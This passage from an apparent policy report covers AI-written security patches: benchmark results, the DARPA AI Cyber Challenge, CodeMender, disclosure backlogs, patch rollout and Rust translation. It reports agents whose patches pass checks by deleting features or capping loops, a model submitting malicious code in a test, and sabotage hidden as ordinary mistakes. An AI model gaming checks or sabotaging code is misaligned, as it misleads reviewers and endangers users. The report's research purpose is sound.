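A model can also stop a crash by removing the feature that crashes. One agent fixed an overflow in nDPI, a program that analyses network traffic, by deleting the whole block of code that extracts information about encrypted connections. Other patches do less obvious damage. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a patch for an image library fixed a memory error but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. When the fault was an infinite loop, agents often added a fixed limit on repetitions without fixing the cause.

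### How often patches are wrong

A few years ago, most AI patches failed to stop even the original crash. Google's first published system fixed 15% of the fuzzing crashes it tried, according to Meta's paper on a patching benchmark (2025). By 2026, Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol could pass 97.3% of the tasks in SEC-bench, a set of 300 known vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs.

Shen and colleagues distrusted that score for two reasons. SEC-bench reruns only the original crashing input, and about a quarter of the patches from the three agents they tested were extremely similar to the developers' published fixes, which suggests that the models were partly reproducing answers from their training data.

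Their own benchmark, PatchBench, has 213 tasks and is designed to avoid both problems. They chose vulnerabilities whose correct fix lies away from the crash, moved each one into a newer version of the same program, and altered the surrounding code so that a remembered patch would not fit. To solve a task, a patch has to stop a family of related crashing inputs, not just the original one. The patched program also has to pass the project's tests and, on harmless inputs, give the same output as a version with a correct, hand-checked fix.

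Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the original crash in 97.2% of tasks and the related crashes in 81.7%, but it solved only 59.2% of tasks. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 stopped the original crash in 97.7% and solved 56.8%. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's solve rate only to 61.5%. In 81 tasks, Codex stopped the original crash but failed another test, and in 41 of those it had added an incomplete check near the crash. Shen and colleagues read the Codex patches that had passed every test, including the stricter ones, and found that 7.1% left part of the cause in place.

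PatchBench probably makes agents look worse than they would on a typical bug, because it excludes vulnerabilities whose cause is at the crash site. Labs have also released stronger models since. In *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*, Kovacs (October 2026) reported that Google's newest model, which vetted defenders are getting first, scored 88.2% on a different benchmark, SEC-bench Pro. That score isn't comparable with PatchBench results, so it doesn't show whether the gap between plausible and correct patches has closed.

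*CodeMechanic* (2026) describes a patching tool that produced 51 plausible patches. A third broke something the program was meant to do, a third blocked the reported error but did less than the developers' repair, and a third were equivalent to that repair.

*How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), from the password-manager company 1Password, tested GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on harder cases. It used six serious vulnerabilities, including one in the Linux kernel and one in Chrome. All six were too recent for the models to have learned the official fixes, which changed several files, functions or code paths. The models wrote 6,480 patches. The researchers threw out 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked for the official fix.

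Of the remaining patches, 26% fixed the vulnerability cleanly and another 20.1% fixed it but changed how the program behaved. The rest left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both. Models produced clean fixes 31% of the time when given a correct diagnosis and correct advice, compared with 15% when given wrong information. A lab that feeds unverified AI bug reports straight into an AI patcher therefore risks getting fewer clean fixes.

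The 1Password figures are less solid than PatchBench's. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet explain in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* that the same two models graded the patches, and people looked at cases where the models disagreed. Results also varied widely among the six vulnerabilities. 1Password has since acknowledged that its cost limits and default tool settings may have held the models back. The study does support the narrower point that models have much more trouble when a fix has to cover several routes to the same flaw.

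The risk from an incomplete patch depends on the attacker. *SoK: Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of repair tools, suggests that such patches can serve as temporary protection while developers turn them into proper fixes. Blocking the one route used by a published exploit may be enough to stop an amateur who reuses it. A state team would study the patched code and look for another route, and in about half of Codex's failures on PatchBench, the problem was a check that didn't cover every route.

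### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge is the main controlled experiment on automated patching, because the organisers knew where most of the vulnerabilities were. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran it from 2023 to 2025 with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on 53 challenges built from real open-source projects, including curl and systemd, which manages services on most Linux machines. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for AI models.

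The organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. They wrote most of these by hand, imitating historical flaws, so that a model couldn't just recall the fix. A patch earned up to six points, and an input that proved a vulnerability earned up to two. Late submissions earned less, and inaccurate ones reduced a team's score. The organisers also tested each patch against every team's proving inputs, which made the test stricter than any team's own checks.

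According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the competing systems analysed 54 million lines of code, found 54 of the planted vulnerabilities and patched 43. Teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. In the semifinal a year earlier, they patched 15 of 59 vulnerabilities and took two hours on average.

DARPA has published two sets of percentages for the same final. On stage, it announced that the teams had found 77% of the 70 planted vulnerabilities and patched 61%. The competition's administrator later determined that there had been only 63, so DARPA changed the figures to 86% and 68%, although the numbers found (54) and patched (43) stayed the same. DARPA's page describes the 68% as a share of the vulnerabilities identified, but it is a share of all 63. The teams patched 80% of the vulnerabilities they found. All these totals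 combine the results of seven systems, so they overstate what a lab would have got from any one system.

DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per competition task. Slides by the programme's manager, Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, show that this is the cost per success of any kind, which could be a patch, an input that proves a vulnerability exists, a correct verdict on a bug report, or a bundle linking several of these. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted vulnerabilities they patched. That figure includes all the searching and the work that several teams duplicated, and it is still far less than a state would spend on an operation against a lab.

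By DARPA's count, the systems also found 18 real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, and the teams supplied patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later reviewed the contest's records and counted 25 vulnerabilities, 12 of them patched. All 11 patches in DARPA's count were for Java programs. The teams patched none of the six real vulnerabilities they found in C code, though maintainers had independently found and fixed one. The sample is tiny, but the lack of C patches matters because much of the operating-system and driver code that a training cluster runs on is in C.

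### What separated the teams

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won by a wide margin. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of that margin to stability, meaning whether a system kept running.

| Team | Final score | Points from patches | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 171.0 | Failed silently on one Java project |
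| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 100.9 | Scoring levelled off after the third of seven phases |
| Theori | 210.7 | 101.6 | Scoring levelled off after the fourth phase; lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 68.8 | Lost 13.5 points for inaccurate submissions |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 54.3 | Several system faults, including a wrong budget setting |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 14.2 | A submission bug cost most of its patch points |
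| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 4.9 | The main scheduling computer ran out of memory |

The most likely cause of the trouble at Trail of Bits and Theori was a single challenge based on Wireshark, a network analyser. The challenge's compiled files took up about a terabyte of disk space. Theori would have come second without its accuracy penalty. 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for proving vulnerabilities but earned almost nothing for patches because of the bug in its submission code.

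To separate the effects of technique from those of engineering, Zhang and colleagues ran simpler tools on the 63 planted vulnerabilities under ideal conditions. Fuzzing alone found 34. Given the crashing inputs, Claude Code correctly patched 33, and a minimal agent taken from Team Atlanta's system patched 31. A system that had applied these tools reliably throughout the final would have placed in the top three.

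The simple agents could patch nine vulnerabilities that none of the seven finalists patched. Team Atlanta's system, for example, allowed 30 minutes per vulnerability, and building Wireshark took most of that time. Neither the finalists nor the simple agents could patch another seven vulnerabilities, all in Java. Four of these were infinite loops, and a hang gives a patching agent much less information about the cause than a crash does.

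The finalists' extra engineering improved accuracy. Claude Code produced plausible patches for 53 vulnerabilities, but expert reviewers rejected its patches for 20 of them (38%). The minimal agent's rejection rate was 46%. Among the finalists, about 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' were wrong. Shellphish had none wrong, probably because it filtered strictly and submitted fewer. The more accurate systems tended to test patches against several crashing inputs, fuzz the patched program or have a model criticise the result.

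That advantage may not last as models improve. When Shen and colleagues ran the top three systems on PatchBench with 2026 models, Team Atlanta's solved 48.4% of the tasks, Trail of Bits' 42.7% and Theori's 29.6%. All three did worse than Codex, a general-purpose agent. Some parts of these systems were built when models needed close guidance. One component of Team Atlanta's system restricts every patch to a single function, which rules out the correct fix for many of the harder vulnerabilities.

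After the final, DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million in prizes for teams that integrated their systems into real infrastructure software. By March 2026, this follow-up work had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects. That is over four times the number of real vulnerabilities DARPA counted in the final, but it doesn't measure how many the systems patched correctly.

### CodeMender

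Google uses CodeMender, a patching agent from Google DeepMind, outside contests. In October 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects over six months, including some with as many as 4.5 million lines of code. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2026) report in *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* that by March 2026 Google was also using CodeMender on its own systems, together with Big Sleep, its agent for finding vulnerabilities. They say the tools can find and fix deep, exploitable flaws in programs as complex as Chrome.

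Google expanded the work in July 2026 with a model for finding, validating and patching vulnerabilities, announced in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026). It also began selling CodeMender as a managed service. According to *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* (Poireault, 2026), the service checks whether a reported vulnerability is exploitable by building an exploit and running it in a sandbox that the customer manages. This helps with false alarms, and the same exploit can later test the patch, though only against that one route of attack.

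*From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) describes how Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source projects. When OSS-Fuzz finds a memory error in a C or C++ project, CodeMender receives the crash details and the source code, investigates several possible causes in parallel and writes a patch. The system checks that the patch compiles, stops the crash and passes the project's tests. Projects that restrict AI-written code don't receive patches.

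Plausible but wrong patches can pass those automatic checks, so the human review that follows is important. During the current test phase, Google's engineers review the patches before sending them to a project. Kilian and Ingram call this review temporary and don't say how many patches the engineers reject. A rejection rate would be the best public evidence of whether CodeMender does better than the agents in PatchBench.

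### Trusting the author

A lab that accepts a model's patch is trusting the model, which can add a vulnerability while fixing another. *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* (2025) notes that earlier studies had shown models writing insecure code, but mostly in coding exercises and isolated snippets. The 1Password experiment used real programs. According to TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*, 2.3% of the patches fixed the old vulnerability but introduced a new one, and 2.2% introduced a new one without fixing the old. At that combined rate, 400 patches would add about 18 vulnerabilities, though easier patches would presumably add fewer.

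A model might also do harm on purpose. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model submitted malicious code to a real software project.

The usual safeguard is a human reviewer who reads the diff, which lists the lines the patch adds and removes. A reviewer who knows the program will probably notice some faults easily, such as a deleted feature, an arbitrary limit on a loop or a check that rejects valid input.

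An incomplete fix is harder to catch because the code that still needs fixing isn't in the diff. A reviewer of the mruby patch would have seen a sensible-looking check in the virtual machine. To reject it, they would have had to ask why the virtual machine was receiving bad data, and then find the mistake in the compiler. Some of the wrong patches in Zhang and colleagues' tests came from gaps in specialist knowledge. In one, the agent confused a network packet's stated length with a length the program had verified. A reviewer without that knowledge could easily make the same mistake.

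Deliberate sabotage is even harder to detect, since the patch's author can choose a flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake. Rerunning the input that caused the original crash doesn't help, because it tests only the old vulnerability. Fuzzing the patched program might expose a new memory error, but probably not a weakened permission check.

Careful review also takes time. Zhang and colleagues tested two simple agents and needed about a person-week to check each one's patches, which covered fewer than 60 vulnerabilities. Generating the patches cost $120 in model fees for one agent and $222 for the other. At that pace of review, one person would need seven or eight weeks to check fixes for the 423 security bugs that Mozilla dealt with in April 2026. A frontier lab could spare someone for that long, but the contest's reviewers were experts examining flaws whose causes the organisers had documented.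 Reviewing patches for unfamiliar code would take longer.

In response to the 1Password study, Anthropic agreed that models now produce patches faster than people can verify them. It recommended running the patched code instead of only inspecting it, and keeping experts as the final reviewers for now. Running the code is a good way to catch unintentional mistakes, because testers can generate many variants of the original crash, as PatchBench does.

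Companies also use AI to review code changes. Google has agents scan every change before it reaches the company's infrastructure, according to *Using AI agents to secure Google infrastructure* (Lagar-Cavilla and Ranganathan, 2026). AI review can keep up with the volume of changes, but a model that reviews its own code, or a similar model's, may miss the same flaws that were missed when the code was written. Mierczuk and colleagues had two models grade each other's patches as well as their own, because the models differed systematically in how they graded their own work.

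The draft SL5 standard already counts AI models as possible insider threats, and a patching agent with permission to change the code that guards model weights would be a well-placed insider. A lab can reduce the risk by letting agents propose changes to that code but not approve them. The code can be small enough for experts to review every change line by line, which isn't possible for the millions of lines in the operating system underneath. In *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats*, Pogorelec (2026) reported in November that Google was adding controls for agents as it expanded CodeMender.

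## From a vulnerability report to a fix running on the machine

Several groups usually have to act before a correct patch runs on the machine an attacker is trying to break into, and a frontier lab employs few of them.

The exposure window is the time during which an attacker could use a vulnerability that is not yet fixed on the machine. It opens at different times for different attackers and closes when the corrected code starts running there. For a state that found the flaw itself, the window may have opened years ago, soon after the owner installed the flawed version. For a criminal who waits for public announcements, it opens on the day of the announcement. Quick patching can therefore remove most of the criminal's window, but only the last part of the state's.

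### Who has to act

When an outsider finds a flaw in open-source software, the fix normally goes through eight stages.

| Stage | Who does it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | The finder, or a security firm the finder hires | Reproducing the flaw, rating its severity, checking whether a fix already exists |
| Private report | The finder | Sending the details to the maintainers, the people who accept changes to the project |
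| Patch | The maintainers | Writing or accepting a fix and reviewing it |
| Release | The maintainers | Publishing a new version that contains the fix |
| Backport | The maintainers, a distributor or a paid supplier | Adapting the fix to older versions that people still use |
| Testing | The operator of the machine | Checking that the update does not break anything else |
| Installation | The operator | Putting the new version on every affected machine |
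| Restart | The operator | Stopping the old program and starting the new one |

Administrators can easily forget to restart programs after installing a fix. A running program keeps using the code it loaded into memory when it started, so a server can have the new version of OpenSSL on disk and still be running the old one. Replacing the core of an operating system usually requires restarting the whole machine.

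Private reports follow a convention called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainers first and the public later. According to Anthropic, the finder usually publishes the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the maintainers finish one sooner. The delay after a patch gives operators time to install it before the details are public.

Writing the patch can be quick. In May 2026, Anthropic said that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a high- or critical-severity bug found by Mythos Preview. They had patched only 75 of the 530 such bugs Anthropic had reported by then, so the average presumably leaves out the slow cases.

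Operators take much longer. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) describes a study by the credit-rating company Moody's in which the median time to fix a flaw was 87 days if attackers were known to be exploiting it and 107 days otherwise. The data are from February 2026, before the year's biggest surge in AI-found vulnerabilities.

These figures come from different samples, so they give only a rough idea of where the time goes. If maintainers take 14 days to write a patch and an operator takes another 107 to install it, an AI that wrote patches instantly would shorten the total by only about 12%. A frontier lab probably installs fixes faster than the median company, which would make the maintainers' time a larger share of the total.

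### Project Glasswing's counts

Anthropic's scans of open-source software provide the most detailed public record of where AI findings get stuck. Anthropic last updated its dashboard on 2 November 2026.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6.1% | 12.4% |
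| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over 164 days, the patched share doubled, while the number of unpatched reports tripled. The total of reported bugs grew by about 21 a day and the total of patched bugs by about three. At three a day, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the existing backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. Not every report will need a patch, because some are wrong and others describe bugs that maintainers will reasonably decide to leave alone. But Anthropic is still sending reports, and other people are scanning the same projects.

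Many findings get stuck before a maintainer hears of them. By November, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 candidates as real, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports that those firms had checked. Some of the remaining confirmed bugs were already known. Anthropic says many others are real but it has not had the capacity to report them. While those bugs wait, anyone else with a good enough model might find them too. Another 3,225 reports went to maintainers without an outside check, often because the maintainers had asked for everything. Together, the checked and unchecked reports covered 680 projects.

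VulnCheck, the vulnerability-data company that questioned Anthropic's true-positive rate, judges the same records much more harshly. It counts only 217 fixes out of all 37,966 candidates, a rate of about 0.6%. The 217 comes from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of the findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, while the 629 is a total on the dashboard.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks down the ledger by status. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries, the ledger had 4,866 findings marked as reported, 193 waiting to be reported and 217 marked as fixed. The reported and fixed entries add up to 5,083, four fewer than the dashboard's total of 5,087 reports. The two counts therefore nearly match on how many bugs Anthropic reported, but differ by about 410 on how many of them maintainers have patched.

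The most likely explanation is that Anthropic is slow to mark entries as fixed. VulnCheck noticed an apparent error in the ledger that inflates the number marked as disclosed. It also compiled a list of 442 CVEs, the public identifiers for known vulnerabilities, that it could attribute to Anthropic. Maintainers usually publish a CVE with or after a fix, so this list suggests that 217 is too low, although some of the 442 may come from Anthropic's work outside the programme. VulnCheck also found that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. That comparison is unreliable too if the ledger is slow to record fixes.

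Maintainers can't patch a bug that nobody has told them about, so 12.4% is the better measure of how they are coping. The share of all AI findings that have led to a fix is much lower, at 1.7% (629 of 37,966). VulnCheck is right that discovery is far ahead of repair, even on Anthropic's own numbers.

VulnCheck sells help in deciding which vulnerabilities deserve attention, so it benefits if people believe that most AI discoveries don't, while Anthropic sells the models that make those discoveries. VulnCheck also reports that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 CVEs. That is reassuring about ordinary crime, but it is weaker evidence about state attackers, who try to avoid detection.

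The patched share rose partly because Anthropic stopped counting duplicates of its own findings, which lowered the total of reported bugs. VulnCheck counted two duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November. With every duplicate included, the share would have been about 9%, still higher than in May.

The duplicates also wasted maintainers' time, because a volunteer who received two differently worded reports of one bug had to work out that they were the same. In early October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports directly to maintainers. By November, the count was 3,225, after Anthropic had removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings.

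Neither count covers what Anthropic's partners fix in their own software. In the programme's first month, about 50 partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Anthropic has withheld most of the details to protect people who haven't updated, and it gave no total for the partners' fixes. That total could be large, since Mozilla's 271 fixes in one version of Firefox exceed VulnCheck's count for the whole open-source effort. The public record therefore probably understates how many vulnerabilities AI has helped to fix, and it is most complete for the projects with the least money.

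### Why owners fix their code faster

Companies that scan their own code avoid most of the early stages. Anthropic's Claude Security, a product for business customers, scans a company's code and suggests a fix for each flaw it finds. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), a person must review and approve every patch. The reviewer usually works for the company that owns the code, so nobody has to write a formal report, wait for someone outside the company to read it, or agree on a publication date.

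In the three weeks after the product's launch, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is about 100 a day, compared with three a day for the open-source programme. Anthropic says the rates differ largely because enterprises fix their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

This explanation is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates the effect. Anthropic didn't say how many customers took part, how serious the flaws were or how many findings the customers left unfixed. Private business code has also had less outside scrutiny than OpenSSL or the Linux kernel, so it probably contains more simple mistakes. Nobody has published a check of whether the 2,100 patches were correct, and patches that pass automatic tests are often incomplete.

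Mozilla's experience suggests that the important difference is having paid staff. Firefox is open source, yet Mozilla fixed hundreds of security bugs in it in one month. Mozilla employs engineers who know the code, runs its own test machines and decides when to release a new version, while many smaller projects do none of these things.

Volunteer maintainers first have to check which reports are real. Anthropic acknowledges that they were already dealing with many poor AI-generated reports when its own began to arrive. Several told the company they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. A suggested patch saves maintainers some of the coding, but they still have to understand the change and deal with its consequences for years.

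PHP, the language behind roughly 70% of websites whose server-side language is known, shows how much judgement a fix can need. On 21 October 2026, the project released patches for two critical vulnerabilities that could, under certain conditions, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) describes the work behind the release. Early signs of the problem behind one vulnerability had appeared during follow-up work to a 2024 security audit funded by a German government agency. To fix it safely, the developers had to make difficult choices about reliability and compatibility with existing programs and third-party extensions. The PHP Foundation, which funds some of the developers, blamed both a lack of resources and weaknesses in how the project made decisions. Paid engineers made the intensive final work possible.

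A model could have sped up parts of that job, such as testing extensions against a proposed fix. Deciding which users' programs a security fix may break is harder to delegate to a model, because the maintainers are accountable for the choice.

### Attempts to relieve the maintainers

Anthropic's first remedy was to send the model's reports directly to projects that opt in, with no human check. It introduced this service, OSS Scanner, in October 2026, and the batch of reports that curl received in November came from it. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that human reviewers could not keep up with the models' findings.

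*Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a test of an early version in which professional testers examined 97 high- and critical-severity findings from 48 projects. They found that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was wrong. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better, especially when they came with a working exploit, which lets an engineer confirm the flaw at once.

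The service also sets no fixed 90-day deadline for unreviewed findings, although one may start if Anthropic later validates the finding. Maintainers can say what kinds of input they consider dangerous and what sort of patch they'd find useful, and they can pause the reports.

All this speeds up reporting but doesn't add people to write, review or release the fixes. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) states that the service is meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious vulnerabilities. It is therefore least suited to projects that can't keep up, which need the most help.

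Money might do more for maintainers. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and in August set up a fund of $35 million in Claude credits for patching widely used projects, automating scans and fixes, and designing software that resists whole classes of attack. Credits can pay for a model to draft patches, but recipients would have to find other money to pay maintainers to review them. Anthropic is also working with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), to help maintainers sort through incoming reports.

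OpenSSF wants governments to fund both audits and the expertise, testing and maintenance needed to resolve their findings. It has been at least as concerned with getting people to adopt fixed versions sooner after release, which was its first priority when the US government asked for advice on open-source security in 2023. It points out that maintainers generally have no control over the machines that run their code.

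Red Hat, the business-software company owned by IBM, has taken the most expensive approach. Its Lightwell programme, launched in June 2026, has $5 billion in backing and 20,000 in-house engineers, according to *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026). A customer reports a vulnerability in the exact version of a program it is using. Red Hat assesses the report, writes a fix for that version and checks with the original project that the fix is technically acceptable. It then builds the corrected program on its own machines, signs it so that the customer can verify where it came from, and leaves the installation to the customer.

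By early October, Lightwell had fixed more than 400 previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used Java libraries. That is a modest number for so large a staff, though Red Hat hasn't said how much of their time the engineers spend on it. Lightwell's more important achievement may be combining the patch, the release and the backport in one service for companies that can't simply move to the newest version. A frontier lab could buy this service or hire people to do the same work. But a fix made only for paying customers leaves everybody else's copy vulnerable, so Lightwell's work with the original projects matters to the libraries' many other users too.

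### Fixes that never reach a released version

Large organisations often keep an old version of a program for years because a newer one might break something that depends on it. According to *Understanding the Practice of Security Patch Management across Multiple Branches* (2022), open-source teams usually support old versions by keeping a separate copy of the code, called a stable branch, for each one. They develop new features in the main branch, copy security fixes from there into the stable branches, and publish corrected old versions at regular intervals.

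Copying a fix from the main branch into a release is called backporting, and people forget to do it. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Bressers (2026) interviewed Nisimi, a researcher at the security company Orca Security who looks for missing backports. Nisimi found well-known projects whose maintainers had fixed a vulnerability in the main branch but never put the fix into the latest release. Anyone who installed that release got the flaw, even though the project's developers considered it fixed.

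Such a gap can be worse than an undiscovered vulnerability because the fix is public. The note attached to the code change often contains a security advisory number. Nisimi found the most serious cases by searching for these numbers, and an attacker could do the same. Nisimi said that scans had turned up thousands of gaps, but this is the researcher's own running total and doesn't show how many an attacker could use.

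In Nisimi's experience, most of the maintainers knew they were fixing a security problem. They missed the backport because it is manual work that depends on knowing which versions the project still supports, and small teams spend their time on features. Some had set up a label to trigger an automatic backport but never used it. An AI agent might do this routine work well, since it mostly involves comparing branches and adapting an existing patch. Missed backports also affect how to read Anthropic's figures, because the dashboard, according to its glossary, counts a bug as patched when a fix has "landed", which can happen well before a version containing it comes out.

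Even after a fix is released, it may not reach the software that needs it. Much cloud software runs in containers, packages that bundle a program with everything it needs. Each container starts from a file called an image, which developers build in layers, often on top of a base layer that another organisation maintains. The University of Maryland's *UMD Study Finds Critical Cloud Security Patches Often Never Reach Their Destination* reports on research with Google that tracked more than 750,000 container images over six years. The research found that 78% of the vulnerabilities that had a patch stayed exposed for more than 30 days.

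The delays occurred even when automatic updates worked, because each layer has to pick up the fix from the one below. Sometimes the bottom layer's maintainers had quietly stopped issuing updates. These abandoned layers accounted for 11% of the vulnerabilities that were never resolved, and 23% in more complex chains of layers. Developers who noticed they weren't getting fixes often couldn't tell who was responsible for providing them.

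*Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (2026) found known vulnerabilities in 96.3% of the images it examined. Images that hadn't been updated within the past year had more of them, with a median of 1,085 each compared with 414 for the rest. Scanners list every flawed component whether or not the program uses it, so most of these flaws are probably irrelevant to what the container does. But they make it harder to notice the few that matter.

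An operator's update habits can matter more than how quickly maintainers release fixes. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compared products that run AI-written code in isolation, which frontier labs also need to do. One of them, arrakis, relies on Cloud Hypervisor, a program that separates virtual machines. Cloud Hypervisor's developers were among the fastest in the comparison, with 12 releases in 464 days, and twice published a patch on the same day as the vulnerability. But arrakis was locked to one version and had no policy for moving to a newer one, so it was at least 471 days behind. Another product, which always took the latest version of its isolation software, had almost no delay. A lab can address this problem without help from volunteers by regularly checking which versions its systems have frozen and why.

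### Bigger updates and the risk of outages

AI has greatly increased the patching that operators have to do. On 13 October 2026, Microsoft released fixes for more than 1,400 vulnerabilities in Windows and its other products. Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, notes that September's total of nearly 1,000 was already about ten times the normal monthly load. In all of 2020, the previous record year, Microsoft patched 1,261. The company credits language models for the number of bugs discovered.

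At least 78 of October's flaws were critical, and attackers were known to be exploiting one of the 1,400 when the patches came out. Microsoft bundles most Windows fixes into a single update, so operators don't have to install 1,400 separate files. But a bundle that changes more code is more likely to break something, and an operator who holds it back because of one faulty change also delays the other fixes. Security experts have warned that updates of this size put extra strain on companies' security teams.

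Many companies were behind on fixing flaws before the autumn. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports data from the security company Detectify on 1,293 firms, where 86% to 97% of unfixed critical and high-severity flaws were more than 90 days old. This suggests that flaws a firm misses at first tend to stay unfixed. It doesn't mean that firms take that long to fix most serious flaws, since the ones they fix quickly drop out of the count.

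Installing updates faster and testing them less, though an obvious response, risks causing outages. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes failures within about a week in November 2026 at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA). Several appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. A failure during a server upgrade contributed to Microsoft's outage, which interrupted email and other office services around the world. The US government said it had no indication that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them.

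The NSA's outage is the only one officially linked to the rush to patch. The US director of national intelligence attributed it to work on fixing flaws that AI had found. One case can't show how often hurried patches cause outages, and it would be a mistake to blame AI for the whole series. But the NSA has far more security expertise than most organisations now trying to patch quickly, so they could have similar problems. Former security officials quoted in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) warned that pressure to fix flaws fast can increase the risk of downtime if the people doing it aren't careful.

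A faulty update could stop a frontier lab's training run on thousands of machines at once. The usual precaution is to install the update on a few machines, watch them and then continue in stages, but this leaves the remaining machines exposed for longer. Some restarts can wait until the run next pauses to save its progress. How long a lab can safely wait depends on whether an attacker can reach the flawed program. The same flaw may justify a risky overnight update on a server that faces the internet but not inside an isolated cluster.

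## Translating C and C++ into memory-safe languages

Each memory error found in C code needs its own patch, which has to go through every stage from private report to machine restart. Translating the whole program into a memory-safe language can remove the need for most such patches. Doing this by hand takes several person-years for even a moderately sized program, according to IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025). AI models have made translation much cheaper, but it is still hard to tell whether the new program does everything the old one did.

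### What Rust prevents

Heartbleed was an out-of-bounds access, because the server read past the end of a message. In C, a function that receives a block of data usually gets only the address where the block starts, and the programmer must track the block's length. Rust normally passes the length along with the address. The compiler adds a check before each access, unless it can prove the position is valid, and the program stops if the check fails.

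Rust prevents use after free differently. One variable owns each piece of data, and the program frees the memory when that variable goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the data through a reference. The compiler works out how long each reference could stay in use and rejects the program with an error if one could outlast the owner. This check happens before the program runs, so it doesn't slow the program down.

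In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) put 20 historical vulnerabilities back into mujs, a JavaScript interpreter written in C, and had AI agents translate it into safe Rust. The translation no longer had the buffer overflows and use-after-free bugs. Rust may not account for all of the improvement, since the model could have learned some of the published fixes in training.

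A failed check still stops the program, so an attacker who can trigger one can take a service down. The compiler also can't check whether a program sends a file to the right person. In *rust-in-peace*, Sergei G (2026) searched real Rust projects with AI agents and confirmed 63 flaws by triggering each one. They included crashes, extreme slowdowns caused by certain inputs, and ordinary logic errors. Two were in Chromium's Rust code for processing images, and six were in OpenAI's Codex. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) counts 44 security advisories for the Rust versions of basic Linux commands that Ubuntu has adopted, none for memory errors.

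Rust's guarantees are also weaker in code that programmers have marked "unsafe". Such code can do a few things the compiler can't check, such as calling a C function or following a raw pointer, which is a bare memory address as in C. Operating systems need some unsafe code to control hardware. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that about 4% of Android's Rust code is unsafe, and most of Rust's checks still apply there. A buffer overflow in unsafe code in the image library CrabbyAVIF nearly became Android's first memory vulnerability in Rust, but Google fixed it before any public release. Android's memory allocator would have made the flaw unexploitable anyway, because it puts inaccessible zones around certain blocks of memory.

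### Where the 70% figure comes from

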